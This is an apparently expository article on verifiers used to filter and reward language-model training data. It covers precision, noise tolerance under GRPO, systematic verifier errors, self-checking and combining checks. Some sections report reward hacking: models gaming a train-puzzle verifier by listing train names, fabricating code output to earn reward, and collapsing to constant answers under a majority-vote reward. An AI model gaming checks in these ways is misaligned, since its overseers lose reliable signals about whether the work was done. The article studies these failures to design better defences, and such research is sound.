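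Average precision can hide this problem. If a set again has 50 easy problems with a pass rate of 80% and 50 hard ones at 2%, with 100 samples for each, the same verifier gives an overall precision of 93%, because most of the accepted outputs come from the easy problems. Capping each problem at four accepted outputs gives the hard problems almost half of the data, but most of their accepted outputs are wrong, so overall precision falls to about 64%. Developers who use a cap to help with hard problems therefore need a stricter verifier.

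The formula treats TPR and FPR as constants, but both can change with the outputs. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without an answer key that caught 68% of wrong outputs from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one, presumably because a strong model's mistakes look more plausible. A better search prompt could have a similar effect. If it raised the pass rate from 2% to 30% but doubled the FPR from 5% to 10%, precision would be 80%, compared with 89% if the FPR had stayed at 5%. That is still much higher than the precision at the original 2% pass rate.

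### Training on games that launch

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, changed the verifier while keeping the rest of the training loop fixed. Their main task was to turn a one-paragraph brief into a complete project for Godot, a program for making video games. The verifier opened the project in Godot without a display and accepted it if it launched with no errors in its scripts, scenes or other files. One round of training went like this:

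1. Fine-tune Qwen3-14B on 111 reference projects from ten families of games.
2. Generate eight projects for each of the 111 briefs.
3. Keep at most two different projects per brief that launch cleanly.
4. Add them to the reference projects and fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model.

The researchers ran three such rounds and tested each model on 25 briefs from four other game families, such as horror and puzzle. They also ran three control experiments, each adding 67 projects to the reference set, the same number as the first round.

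| Training data | Clean launches | Coverage with 32 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Reference projects only | 8.8% | 84% |
| Round 1 | 13.6% | 88% |
| Round 2 | 30.9% | 100% |
| Round 3 | 42.2% | 100% |
| Control: lenient filter | 8.6% | 84% |
| Control: duplicated references | 5.6% | 84% |
| Control: projects from a later model | 22.4% | 100% |

The lenient filter also opened each project in Godot, but it ignored script errors. It accepted 887 of the 888 projects from the first model, although only 73 of them launched cleanly. Of the 67 projects in the control experiment, 54 were broken, and training on them erased the whole gain from the first round.

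In the second control, the researchers duplicated 67 reference projects for the same tasks as the first round's new projects. This lowered the launch rate, so training more on those tasks doesn't explain the improvement. The third control used 67 clean projects from a later model and did much better than round 1, which suggests that the later rounds benefited from better projects as well as more of them.

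Retraining with three random seeds gave similar results, averaging 43.7% after the third round. The loop also worked on a model with 8 billion parameters, though its launch rate rose only from 3.5% to 17.0%.

A project can launch without being the game the brief asked for. Projects that both launched and followed the brief rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100 attempts, as rated by a separate judge that the researchers never used for training. Clean launches rose faster, and dividing the two rates suggests that the share of launching projects that followed the brief fell from about 57% to 34%. A drop like this would be expected from a filter that doesn't check projects against the brief, but the later models may also have launched more projects for difficult briefs.

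### What each kind of error costs

To measure the effect of precision more exactly, Zhou and colleagues used APPS, a set of programming problems with hidden tests. They started with a version of Qwen3-4B that solved 20.4% of 470 held-out problems. They built training sets of 1,300 programs each, replacing some correct programs with wrong ones for the same problems.

| Precision of the training set | Gain in pass@1, in points | Gain if proportional to precision |
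|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.70 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The gain was almost exactly proportional to precision. If the same rate held in the earlier example, training on data collected at a 2% pass rate would produce a gain of about 2.1 points, and training on the same number of accepted outputs collected at a 30% pass rate would produce a gain of about 6.6 points.

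How wrong the incorrect programs are also matters. In a related experiment, training on programs that passed at least half of the tests, but not all, raised pass@1 by 2.11 points. Training on programs selected only for having valid syntax and failing at least one test gave no gain. The proportional rule therefore summarizes these experiments well, but it probably depends on the mix of errors.

False negatives do almost no harm. One experiment used 48 samples per problem and training sets of 944 programs. Hiding three quarters of the correct programs for each problem and filling the set from the rest changed pass@1 by only −0.03 points. Replacing a quarter of the programs with wrong ones lowered it by 1.58 points.

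A follow-up experiment confirmed that wrong programs do harm even when they don't displace correct ones. Training on 708 correct programs gave a result 1.27 points better than training on the same 708 plus 236 wrong ones, although the smaller set gave the model fewer updates.

The result on false negatives depends on enough correct programs remaining for every problem. A real verifier may reject every correct answer to some problems, or every answer that uses an unusual method. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct outputs on the hardest quarter of its problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter. Errors like these change what the model can learn, and drawing more samples doesn't fully correct them.

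### More samples need a stricter filter

Sampling more did not make up for a poor filter in an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, who drew either 8 or 32 programs per problem and kept the size of the training set fixed. With a strict filter, which required a program to pass every test, drawing 32 programs instead of 8 added 1.62 points. With a lenient filter, which accepted programs that passed at least half of the tests but not all, it added 0.31 points, which is within the noise. The strict filter with 8 samples beat the lenient one with 32 by 1.78 points.

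This comparison is extreme because the lenient filter excluded every fully correct program. Extra samples would probably help more with a lenient filter that also accepted correct programs.

Still, there is a general reason to expect the pattern. A larger search helps mainly by finding correct outputs for problems the model rarely solves, and false positives do the most damage on those problems. If the model never solves a problem, every output the verifier accepts is wrong. On such a problem, a verifier with a 1% false positive rate has an 8% chance of accepting at least one of 8 samples, and a 28% chance of accepting at least one of 32.

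A stricter verifier requires more attempts to collect the same number of accepted projects. The strict launch check used as many resources per project as the lenient one, but it accepted only 8% of the first model's projects, so each accepted project takes about twelve attempts.

### Why reinforcement learning tolerates some noise

Several studies of reinforcement learning reach a more relaxed conclusion about verifier errors. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO with a verifier that errs at random. A correct output earns an average reward of TPR and a wrong one earns FPR. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from both, so what matters is the difference between them, known as Youden's index:

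J = TPR − FPR

If w is the probability of a wrong output, their simplest model gives

dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, w falls towards zero, however noisy the verifier is. When J is zero, the model learns nothing, and when J is negative, it gets worse. Noise therefore changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, as long as the verifier is better than chance and the model sometimes produces a correct output.

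The verifier in the earlier example has a J of 0.90 at every pass rate, which is close to perfect, but its precision falls to 28% on hard problems. Which number matters depends on the training method. GRPO also trains against the wrong outputs that the verifier rejects, and these outnumber the wrong outputs it accepts by 19 to 1. Filtering discards the rejected outputs, so nothing counteracts the wrong ones that pass.

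Filtering can still help in this example. The filtered data is 28% correct, so a model that is right 2% of the time would reach a pass rate of 28% if it fitted the data perfectly. But it would also learn many wrong answers, and real training sets are too small to rely on a perfect fit.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems with random verifier errors. They randomly selected groups of attempts at the same problem and reversed every test result in those groups. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within one point of the score from training with a correct verifier. With 30% reversed, it was about two points below that baseline, and with 40% it dropped substantially.

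Reversing the verifier's results for a whole group of attempts is an unusually mild kind of noise. It reverses the direction of that group's update, so with 20% of groups reversed, the average update still points the right way but is 60% of its normal size. The researchers also redrew the errors each time the model saw a problem. Reversing the results of individual attempts did more damage. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 with no noise.

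With a filter, a reversed group would seriously harm the training set on a hard problem, because all of the group's wrong outputs would be added to it. At a pass rate of 2%, if 10% of the groups were reversed, only about 16% of the outputs kept would be correct.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a judge, a language model that predicted the test results. The best score was 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters and 0.704 with one of 4 billion. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct outputs, but a larger share of the outputs the smaller one accepted were incorrect. Each result comes from one run, and the researchers say their experiments don't establish a safe error rate or cover errors that persist through training.

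Zhou and colleagues also compared the two kinds of error under GRPO. They gave one verifier a false positive rate of 25% and another a false negative rate of 25%, so that J was the same for both. By the end of training, 62.9% of the model's attempts on the training problems were correct with the false positives, 60.8% with the false negatives, and 69.6% with a correct verifier. False negatives did almost no harm with the filter, but they hurt here because GRPO trains the model away from correct outputs that the verifier rejects. If all eight outputs in a group are correct and the verifier rejects two, those two get a weight of about −1.73. Accuracy on new problems was also lower with the false negatives than with the false positives, but the difference was within the noise.

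### Errors that repeat

Repeated filtering reduces the effect of a verifier's random errors, but not of systematic errors, which affect the same kind of output every time. The model in the earlier example would reach a pass rate of 28% by fitting the accepted outputs perfectly. If the verifier errs at random, filtering this model's outputs raises precision to 88%. But if the verifier always accepts the same wrong answers, the model now gives no other wrong answers, and filtering again with the same verifier removes none of them.

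Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied systematic verifier errors in reinforcement learning. Their models added and subtracted decimal numbers, and the verifier accepted every correct answer plus any output that contained a chosen word. With a correct verifier, accuracy reached 85.6%, according to Gupta and Joshi. With "Certainly" as the word, it levelled off at 64.3%, because the model could earn full reward without answering correctly. With "python", it collapsed to 0.6% as the model learned to write code and then make up the code's output.

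The result depended largely on how often the model already used the word and whether outputs with the word were better or worse than average. The initial error rate did not predict the result well. In another test, the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one. Accepting only the answers on one side of the correct one reduced false positives at the start but made the final result worse, apparently because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

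Systematic false negatives were less harmful. When one verifier rejected every answer written in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. A filter with this flaw would produce a small training set of correct answers, nearly all in other languages, and measuring precision alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

The same number of verifier errors can also have different effects depending on whether the errors repeat across problems. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up about 13% of the accepted outputs. After training, this share fell to 2.5% when every problem had a different accepted wrong answer. When all the problems shared the same one, it was 16.0% on average, although the result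 varied a lot between runs.

When the verifier rejects a wrong answer on 63 problems but accepts it on one, training against the answer on the 63 also makes it less likely on the one, because the problems share the model's parameters. Filtered fine-tuning probably lacks this protection because it never trains against rejected answers.

A verifier's natural errors may do less harm than the ones researchers design. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared weak and improved test suites for programming problems. In three model families, the weak tests did not make wrong programs more common on average, but nearly half of the reward they gave by mistake went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable set of problems. The effect of errors also depends on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers in the answer key with the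 model's most common wrong answer. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept improving with up to 70% of the key corrupted, while Llama did worse at 50%.

### When strict tests throw away good data

Generated tests can make a filter too strict. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) had a strong model write programming problems, solutions and tests. They then fine-tuned a smaller model on 70,000 of the solutions that passed. Requiring a solution to pass two tests instead of one improved the smaller model by three points. Requiring three or four made it worse, because the extra tests removed a disproportionate share of the hard problems.

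In one study, accepting solutions that passed 60% to 80% of the tests gave better results than requiring them to pass every test, but only when the tests were good. Lowering the required pass rate to 70% reduced the score on a difficult benchmark by half a point with simple tests, but raised it by one point with tests aimed at edge cases.

Part of the reason is that many of the rejected programs were correct. Human programmers reviewed 300 examples and judged only 21% of the test suites to be both correct and complete. Of the programs that had failed the generated tests, 49% passed tests the programmers wrote themselves. So a program that passes 70% of the generated tests may be correct and fail the rest because those tests are wrong.

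These results seem to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found that strict filtering worked better and false negatives did almost no harm, but the experiments differ in two ways. Zhou and colleagues hid correct programs evenly within each problem, so the mix of problems stayed the same, whereas the generated tests removed hard problems. Gureja and colleagues also used solutions from a strong teacher, which were probably correct much more often than those from the 4-billion-parameter model that Zhou and colleagues used. If 80% of solutions are already correct, a verifier with a TPR of 95% gives 95% precision even with an FPR of 20%, so stricter filtering can improve precision only slightly, and discarding hard problems can do more harm.

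Correctness still mattered in Gureja and colleagues' experiments. Training on solutions that passed the tests gave a model three points better than training on failing solutions to the same problems. For a weak model, it is therefore sensible to keep the strict rule and repair the tests, and to relax the rule only where the tests are doubtful.

### Outputs that game the verifier

A model games a verifier when its output passes the verifier's check without doing the task. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, using puzzles in which a model is shown several trains and has to find a general rule for which ones travel east. The verifier checked only whether the answer gave the right direction for each train shown. Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule, and sometimes wrote the list to look like a rule.

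The researchers detected answers that only listed trains by name by renaming the trains and checking the same answer again. A real rule, such as "trains with a red car go east", still works after the names change, but a list of names doesn't. They then trained two copies of a model with reinforcement learning, one with the ordinary check and one with the renaming check. The copy trained with the ordinary check increasingly gave answers that failed after renaming, while the other did not.

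Gaming was much more common on hard puzzles. Across all the models, the ten easier levels produced 40 gamed answers and the ten harder levels produced 458. Filtering makes this worse because it removes failed attempts, so when honest solutions are rare, gamed outputs can make up most of the training data. If a model solves a problem honestly in 0.1% of attempts and games the verifier in 1%, about 91% of the accepted outputs are gamed.

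### Hidden tests, independent checks and audits

The simplest defence is to hide the tests from the model, so that it can't write a program around the expected results. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a verifier that runs only visible tests can reward code that doesn't do the task. Hiding the tests doesn't help with bugs that no test covers, so developers also need tests for edge cases. The same paper proposes attacking the verifier before training starts, by feeding it many unusual or deliberately wrong outputs and fixing the flaws that make it accept wrong ones.

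Requiring an output to pass two different checks can greatly increase precision. Suppose each check has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, and their errors are independent. Together they accept 90% of correct outputs and 0.25% of wrong ones. If 2% of outputs are correct, adding the second check raises precision from 28% to 88%. But if the second check accepts half of the wrong outputs that got past the first, precision is only about 42%.

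Adding judges of the same kind helps less than it seems to. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which nine language-model judges made such similar mistakes that together they gave about as much information as two independent judges. It is better to combine checks that fail for different reasons, such as a test suite and a renamed version of the problem.

Developers also need to audit some of the accepted outputs by hand or with a more expensive verifier. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that the training record alone gives no advantage in detecting wrong outputs that the verifier accepted. With an FPR of 5%, a verifier accepts about 5 of 100 samples on a problem the model never solves, and about 7 of 100 on one it solves 2% of the time. That difference is too small to tell the two problems apart reliably.

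If an audit of 100 randomly chosen outputs finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%. But a random sample will contain mostly easy problems, where precision is high, so developers should audit problems with low acceptance rates separately. They should also look for the same mistake on different problems. Li and colleagues found that two repairs to the verifier that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart. They recommend fixing the mistakes that the model already repeats across problems.

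Auditing a verifier can take fairly little work when its errors are concentrated in a few problems. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that used 16 samples per programming problem to find weak tests. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the expected false positives.

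## Can a model check its own work without reinforcing its own mistakes?

A model that judges its own outputs can improve its training data as long as it accepts correct outputs more often than wrong ones. But whatever caused a mistake, such as a misremembered formula, may also lead the model to accept that mistake when checking its work. Training on mistakes accepted for this reason makes them more frequent (circular reinforcement).

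### One shared mistake

In an invented example, a model answers a hard problem correctly 2% of the time and makes one particular mistake 40% of the time. Its remaining outputs are spread evenly over 29 other wrong answers. The same model then judges these answers. It accepts 95% of the correct answers and 5% of the other wrong answers, but it accepts the particular mistake 90% of the time because it tends to repeat that mistake when it reworks the problem.

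| Output | Among 1,000 samples | Acceptance rate | Accepted | Share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 95% | 19 | 5% |
| Shared mistake | 400 | 90% | 360 | 88% |
| Other mistakes | 580 | 5% | 29 | 7% |

A model that fitted the accepted outputs perfectly would now make the shared mistake 88% of the time, and another round would raise this to 94%. Someone who saw only the judge's verdicts would think training was going well, because the judge accepted 41% of the original model's outputs and would accept 84% of the new model's. But the true pass rate would have risen only from 2% to about 5%.

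An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this. If developers showed the judge each of the 30 wrong answers once, it would accept about 8% of them. On the wrong answers the model actually gives, the false positive rate is 40%. Let a(e) be the probability that the judge accepts the wrong answer e, and g(e) the probability that the model gives it. With bars for averages over the different wrong answers,

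false positive rate on the model's own outputs = ā + Cov(a, g) / ḡ

The covariance measures whether the judge is more likely to accept the mistakes that the model makes more often. It contributes 32 of the 40 percentage points here. Testing the judge on wrong answers from people or other models mostly misses this contribution.

Asking the same judge again doesn't help much. Suppose it votes five times and an output needs all five votes to pass. Even if the votes were independent, 77% of the correct outputs would pass, but so would 59% of those with the shared mistake. Almost none of the other outputs would pass, and precision would rise from 5% to 6%.

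### The generation-verification gap

In 2024, researchers proposed a way to measure whether a model's checking adds anything at all. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of a model's outputs after filtering or reweighting by its own verdicts, minus their accuracy before. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, the gap on one problem is precision minus the pass rate p:

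gap = p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR) / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

The gap is positive whenever the judge accepts correct outputs at a higher rate than wrong ones. The relative gap divides the improvement on each problem by the largest improvement possible, so that a model with 99% accuracy doesn't look like a poor judge just because it has little room to improve.

A positive gap doesn't rule out circular reinforcement. In the invented example, the gap is 2.7 points in the first round, even though the filter more than doubles the frequency of the shared mistake. The gap falls to 0.6 points in the second round because the judge accepts nearly all the remaining errors.

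Song and colleagues measured the gap for several families of models that had only been pretrained. Each model wrote 128 answers per problem and judged each answer once. They compared three kinds of check: the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", a written assessment ending in a verdict or a score, and a knockout tournament between pairs of answers. With almost all of these checks, the smallest models had no positive gap on grade-school and competition mathematics. With some checks, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. When asked to score their own answers from 1 to 10, the models gave 10 more often than any other score.

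A task can be easy to check in principle but still too hard for a model to check. Anyone can verify a completed 4-by-4 sudoku by looking for repeated digits. Yet of the four Qwen-2 models tested, only the largest, with 72 billion parameters, benefited much from filtering its answers by its own verdicts. It solved 8.8% of the puzzles without filtering and 17 percentage points more with it. The other three gained almost nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that these smaller models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in pretraining but few checked sudokus.

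With a fixed judge, the gap shrank as the generator became more capable, which fits Gupta and Joshi's example of a judge that missed more of a strong generator's errors. When the researchers trained each model on its own filtered outputs, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at every size from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

### Majority agreement as the reward

Agreement between samples is probably the simplest check a model can apply to itself. Stein and colleagues used it to filter a fixed dataset. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used it as the reward in reinforcement learning and recomputed it as the model changed. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems. Each answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer to its problem, and 0 otherwise.

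A majority-vote verifier always accepts the model's most common answer, even when it is wrong. Suppose 15 of 32 answers share one mistake, 12 are correct and the other 5 are all different. The verifier gives the 15 wrong answers a reward of 1 and the rest a reward of 0. The training algorithm then adjusts each answer's reward by subtracting the average reward of the other 31. Each answer with the shared mistake gets a weight of +0.55 and each correct one gets −0.48, so the update makes the correct answer less likely. Majority voting helps only on problems where the correct answer is already the most common.

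That was true often enough for the method to work well at first. The researchers tested the model on recent competition problems it had not trained on. After training on the MATH dataset or on older AIME problems, it did about as well as a copy trained with the real answers. On DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, it reached about 75% of the final accuracy of a copy trained with the real answers. With each of the three training sets, its best accuracy was roughly double the original model's. Some of this gain could have come from learning the answer format, since Chaudhry found that rewarding format alone can raise accuracy.

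On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the copy trained on real answers kept improving. The reward jumped when accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with a few meaningless tokens and the answer 1. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal solution to the task they set, because agreement is perfect if every sample gives the same answer to every problem. (They call the failure model collapse, a term that more often refers to repeated training on unfiltered outputs.) The same thing happened on MATH after more than two passes over the data, and a 14-billion-parameter model also collapsed on DAPO.

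Computing the majority answers once with the original model and keeping them fixed made training much more stable, with similar accuracy. The fixed labels still contain the original model's mistakes, but the model being trained can no longer get a reward by changing what counts as correct. For example, if it answered 1 to every question, it would match very few of the labels.

Training only on the easiest third of DAPO also prevented collapse, even after three passes, and reached about the same accuracy as training with real answers on the full set. The researchers could choose these problems without labels, by how strongly the samples agreed. The samples soon matched the majority about 90% of the time, so a degenerate strategy had little left to gain. They note that longer training might still cause collapse.

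### Three checks and unanimous votes

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, kept the generator fixed while it judged its outputs, and used a much stricter check than agreement. They started with about 53,000 mathematics questions, 26,000 science questions and 9,000 coding questions, and threw away the answers that came with them. The procedure for each question was:

1. Sample eight solutions from the model and drop any that are unfinished or lack a final answer.
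2. Show the model a solution without its question and ask what the question was. Then ask whether the guess matches the real question.
3. Ask the model to look for factual errors, calculation errors and faulty logic.
4. Ask it to work out its own solution and decide whether the answer is completely correct.
5. Repeat each of these three checks five times, and accept the solution only if every verdict is positive.
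6. Keep the first accepted solution and fine-tune the model on it.

The second step catches solutions that answer a different question, but not those that answer the right question incorrectly. The fourth step is the most likely to repeat the original mistake, because a model with a wrong belief may reach the same wrong answer when it solves the problem again.

The table gives the average gain in percentage points on two test benchmarks per subject. (The larger figures in the paper's abstract, such as 16.7 points for mathematics, are sums over the two benchmarks.)

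| Model | Mathematics | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +3.2 | +4.4 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.6 | +2.7 | +5.0 |

All the averages rose, which is impressive for a method that uses no answer key, tests or stronger model. The smallest model did slightly worse on one of its science benchmarks. Lee and Liang suggest that a weak model may struggle to write or recognise good solutions, and that a stronger one may already solve many of the questions.

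They then varied the number of samples and votes for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Samples per question | Votes per check | Mathematics | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | +2.4 | +3.3 | −1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | +3.2 | +3.7 | +1.6 |
| 1 | 5 | +1.5 | +2.6 | +4.0 |
| 8 | 1 | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.4 |
| 8 | 5 | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |

Drawing eight samples instead of one made almost no difference when each check used one vote. With five votes, it helped in all three subjects, though only slightly for code. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that a larger search needs a stricter filter. More votes could hurt when there was only one sample to judge, probably because too few solutions passed.

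Training on unfiltered code made the model worse, though training on unfiltered mathematics and science solutions still helped. Weakly filtered code sometimes hurt too. The average score fell by 1.3 points with four samples and one vote per check.

The results vary unevenly with the number of samples and votes. Four samples and three votes gave the best science average, 6.6 points, and one sample with three votes did nearly as well on code as eight samples with five. Averaging over ten runs removes much of the sampling noise, but the two mathematics tests have only 30 problems each, so the ten-point gain on one of them amounts to about three problems. Eight samples and five votes may therefore not be the best setting.

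Dividing the check into three parts seemed to help. With a single prompt asking whether the solution was correct, and still with eight samples and five unanimous votes, the mathematics average rose by 4.9 points, compared with 8.4 for the three-part check. Training on every accepted solution instead of only the first for each question also raised the average by 4.9 points, perhaps because easy questions then supplied more of the data.

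Lee and Liang also used the same checks when answering test questions, without training the model. This took up to 168 model calls per problem. The trained model used one call per problem and scored higher in five of six comparisons.

These experiments show that self-checking can raise average accuracy, but not that it avoids circular reinforcement. In the invented example above, average accuracy rose even as the shared mistake took over. A direct test would count how often the model gives its most common wrong answer to each problem before and after training. The gains could also come simply from the model learning to finish within the length limit, since the first step removes unfinished solutions. The 8-billion-parameter model began with lower code scores than the 4-billion one, which is a little suspicious.

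According to the paper, the judge may accept wrong solutions, reject useful ones and work better in some subjects than in others. Training may also reinforce systematic mistakes, favour whatever the judge rates highly and make the model more confident in flawed reasoning.

### Training the checker with the solution in view

If a model can't see its own mistake, showing it a correct solution may help. It then only has to compare two solutions instead of solving the problem again. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, trained a checker this way. A teacher copy of the model sees the problem, an attempt and a reference solution, and writes a verdict with an explanation of what went wrong. A student copy sees only the problem and the attempt. Training moves the student towards the teacher:

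L(θ) = E over x and y, of D(V_θ(· | x, y) ‖ V_teacher(· | x, y, reference)) + λ · L_verdict

Here x is a problem, y is the generator's attempt and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. The last term is a reinforcement learning loss that rewards correct verdicts. The method is a form of on-policy context distillation in which the reference solution serves as the helpful prompt. Imitating the teacher's stored explanations gave no improvement.

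The researchers tested the checker in a loop where the generator, Qwen3-8B, revised its solution after each rejection, for up to 20 rounds. They used DAPO problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than 20% of the time. On problems it had solved at least once in 32 attempts, final accuracy was 20.6% with an untrained checker and 27.4% with the trained one. On problems it had never solved, accuracy was 5.5% with the trained checker. Without a checker, Qwen3-32B, which is four times larger, scored 17.8% on the first group and 2.7% on the second.

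The improvement was much larger on science questions. On the ones Qwen3-8B had never solved, accuracy was 1.5% with no checker, 2.1% when the model checked its own work without being trained to, and 21.0% with the trained checker. Training on right-or-wrong verdicts alone helped only slightly on the mathematics problems, which suggests that the reference solution provides information the verdicts don't.

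At the same acceptance rate, solutions that the trained checker accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct. This would be a large improvement for a data filter, especially on hard problems where precision is low. But Wu and Raghunathan did not use the checker to select fine-tuning data, so its value for that purpose is an inference.

The researchers also used the checker in reinforcement learning. They started with a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning, let it revise its solutions using the checker's feedback, and rewarded it if the final answer matched the answer key. Its accuracy on the first attempt, before any feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the easier group of problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the harder one. The same amount of further ordinary training did not improve its accuracy.

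Most of this improvement didn't depend on the trained checker. Across both groups, accuracy on the first attempt rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained checker, and to 29.8% when the generator checked its own work. After 20 rounds of revision the difference was larger, with 43.3% for the trained checker and 39.4% for self-checking. Self-checking was relatively safe here because the answer key still decided the reward. If the checker wrongly accepted a solution, the generator lost a chance to revise it but got no reward for the mistake.

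The method needs reference solutions during training but not afterwards. Wu and Raghunathan leave open whether it works for larger models, for code or for open-ended questions. The trained checker could still miss any mistake that it can recognise only when given the reference.

### Verifiers that models write or learn

A model can write a program to check its outputs instead of judging each one itself. The model doesn't control the result of running the program, although it still decides what the program tests.

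*Self-Play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoIF, a system in which a model writes code to check whether responses follow instructions such as "keep your response under 20 characters". The model expands a small set of handwritten instructions, then writes several checking functions and several test cases for each one. AutoIF keeps a function only if it runs and gets more than half of the test cases right, and keeps a test case only if more than half of the functions get it right. The model then translates each remaining function back into an instruction, and a separate language model removes the original instruction if the two contradict each other.

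The two filters catch different mistakes. If one function counts words instead of characters, it will probably fail the test cases. If all the functions and test cases count words, the functions will pass, but back-translation will produce "under 20 words" and reveal the mistake. A smaller shared mistake, such as miscounting spaces, could pass both filters.

AutoIF then adds the instructions to real user queries, samples responses, and keeps those that pass more than half of the functions. A final filter removes cases where the instruction makes no sense for the query, such as a request for a two-word news article.

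Training LLaMA3-70B on its own data raised its score from 88.8% to 90.4% on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. On FollowBench, which includes instructions that need a human or a language model to judge, its score rose from 60.9% to 66.5%. So the training also helped with instructions that a simple program couldn't check.

Dong and colleagues measured the effect of the filters by training a smaller model, Qwen2-7B, on data from Qwen2-72B. With every filter, its IFEval score rose by 4.5 points. Removing the cross-checks between functions and test cases reduced this gain by 3.0 points, more than removing any other single filter did. Without any filters, the score rose by only 0.7 points.

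*AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) searches for checking functions much as GEPA searches for prompts. It starts with model outputs labelled right or wrong. A language model writes several small bundles of Python checks, and each bundle is scored by its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The method then picks a bundle to revise, favouring those with high scores, few functions and few previous revisions. It shows a language model some of the outputs the bundle wrongly accepted or rejected and asks for improved versions. After 20 steps, the best bundles contained between one and six functions.

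GPT-5.4's first checks were poor, but after it received feedback on their errors, F1 rose from 38.8 to 80.1 on AIME problems and from 30.1 to 85.1 on a benchmark of complex function calls. The final scores are probably optimistic, because they seem to have been measured on the same labelled outputs that guided the search. The researchers also tested the checks on another model's outputs, though still on the same problems. The AIME checks scored 74.8, but the function-call checks scored 49.7, no better than their first version did on those outputs.

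GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by 1.6 to 17.0 points, depending on the benchmark, when it could call the checks while answering. Nobody has yet shown that such checks select good training data. F1 isn't the best target for that purpose, because it weighs precision and recall equally, and a filter for hard problems needs precision much more than recall.

V-STaR (Hosseini et al., 2024) keeps the incorrect attempts that ordinary filtering discards and pairs them with correct ones to train a separate verifier to prefer the correct attempt. At test time, the verifier picks the best of many candidate answers. Because it trains on the generator's failures, with labels from outside the model, the verifier can learn to reject mistakes that the generator makes often. It can only learn this on problems with known answers, and has to generalise to problems without them.

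FUSE combines several verifiers without using any labels. That may sound impossible, but a standard statistical argument shows how agreement between verifiers can reveal their accuracy. Suppose the errors of verifiers 1, 2 and 3 are independent once we know whether an output is correct. The covariance between the verdicts of verifiers i and j is then

Cᵢⱼ = p(1 − p) · Jᵢ · Jⱼ

where p is the pass rate and J is again Youden's index, TPR − FPR. It follows that C₁₂ · C₁₃ / C₂₃ equals p(1 − p) · J₁². Everything on the left can be measured without labels, so the verifiers can be ranked as long as they are all better than chance.

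This calculation fails when verifiers share mistakes. If p is 50% and every verifier has a J of 0.6, the covariance between any two is 0.09. If verifiers 1 and 2 share enough mistakes to double their covariance to 0.18, the formula estimates a J of 0.85 for each of them and 0.42 for verifier 3. It overrates the two verifiers that make the same errors and underrates the one that could reveal those errors. A method without labels therefore has to account for dependence between verifiers, and agreement alone can't prove that it has done so correctly.

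### Designing a check that catches shared mistakes

The most useful thing to add is information the generator didn't have. Song and colleagues tested four Qwen-2 models on trivia questions and found that the gap was below one point at every size, even for a model that answered 41% of the questions correctly. If a model has the wrong date for a battle, thinking longer is unlikely to help. A judge for factual questions needs a document to consult, just as one for code needs to run the program. When developers have reference solutions for only some problems, Wu and Raghunathan's results suggest using them to train the checker as well as to check those problems.

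Adding a different kind of check usually helps more than adding another vote from the same judge. In the invented example, five votes from the same judge raised precision from 5% to 6%. Precision would rise to 48% if the judge were instead combined with a test that the model didn't write, and that test accepted 95% of correct answers and only 5% of wrong ones, including those with the shared mistake. Even questioning one model in different ways can help. Song and colleagues found low correlations between the verdicts of their checks. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one check had a gap of 5.3 points and another had 2.8, and requiring both gave 7.7. They had already chosen the best threshold for each check, so greater strictness alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

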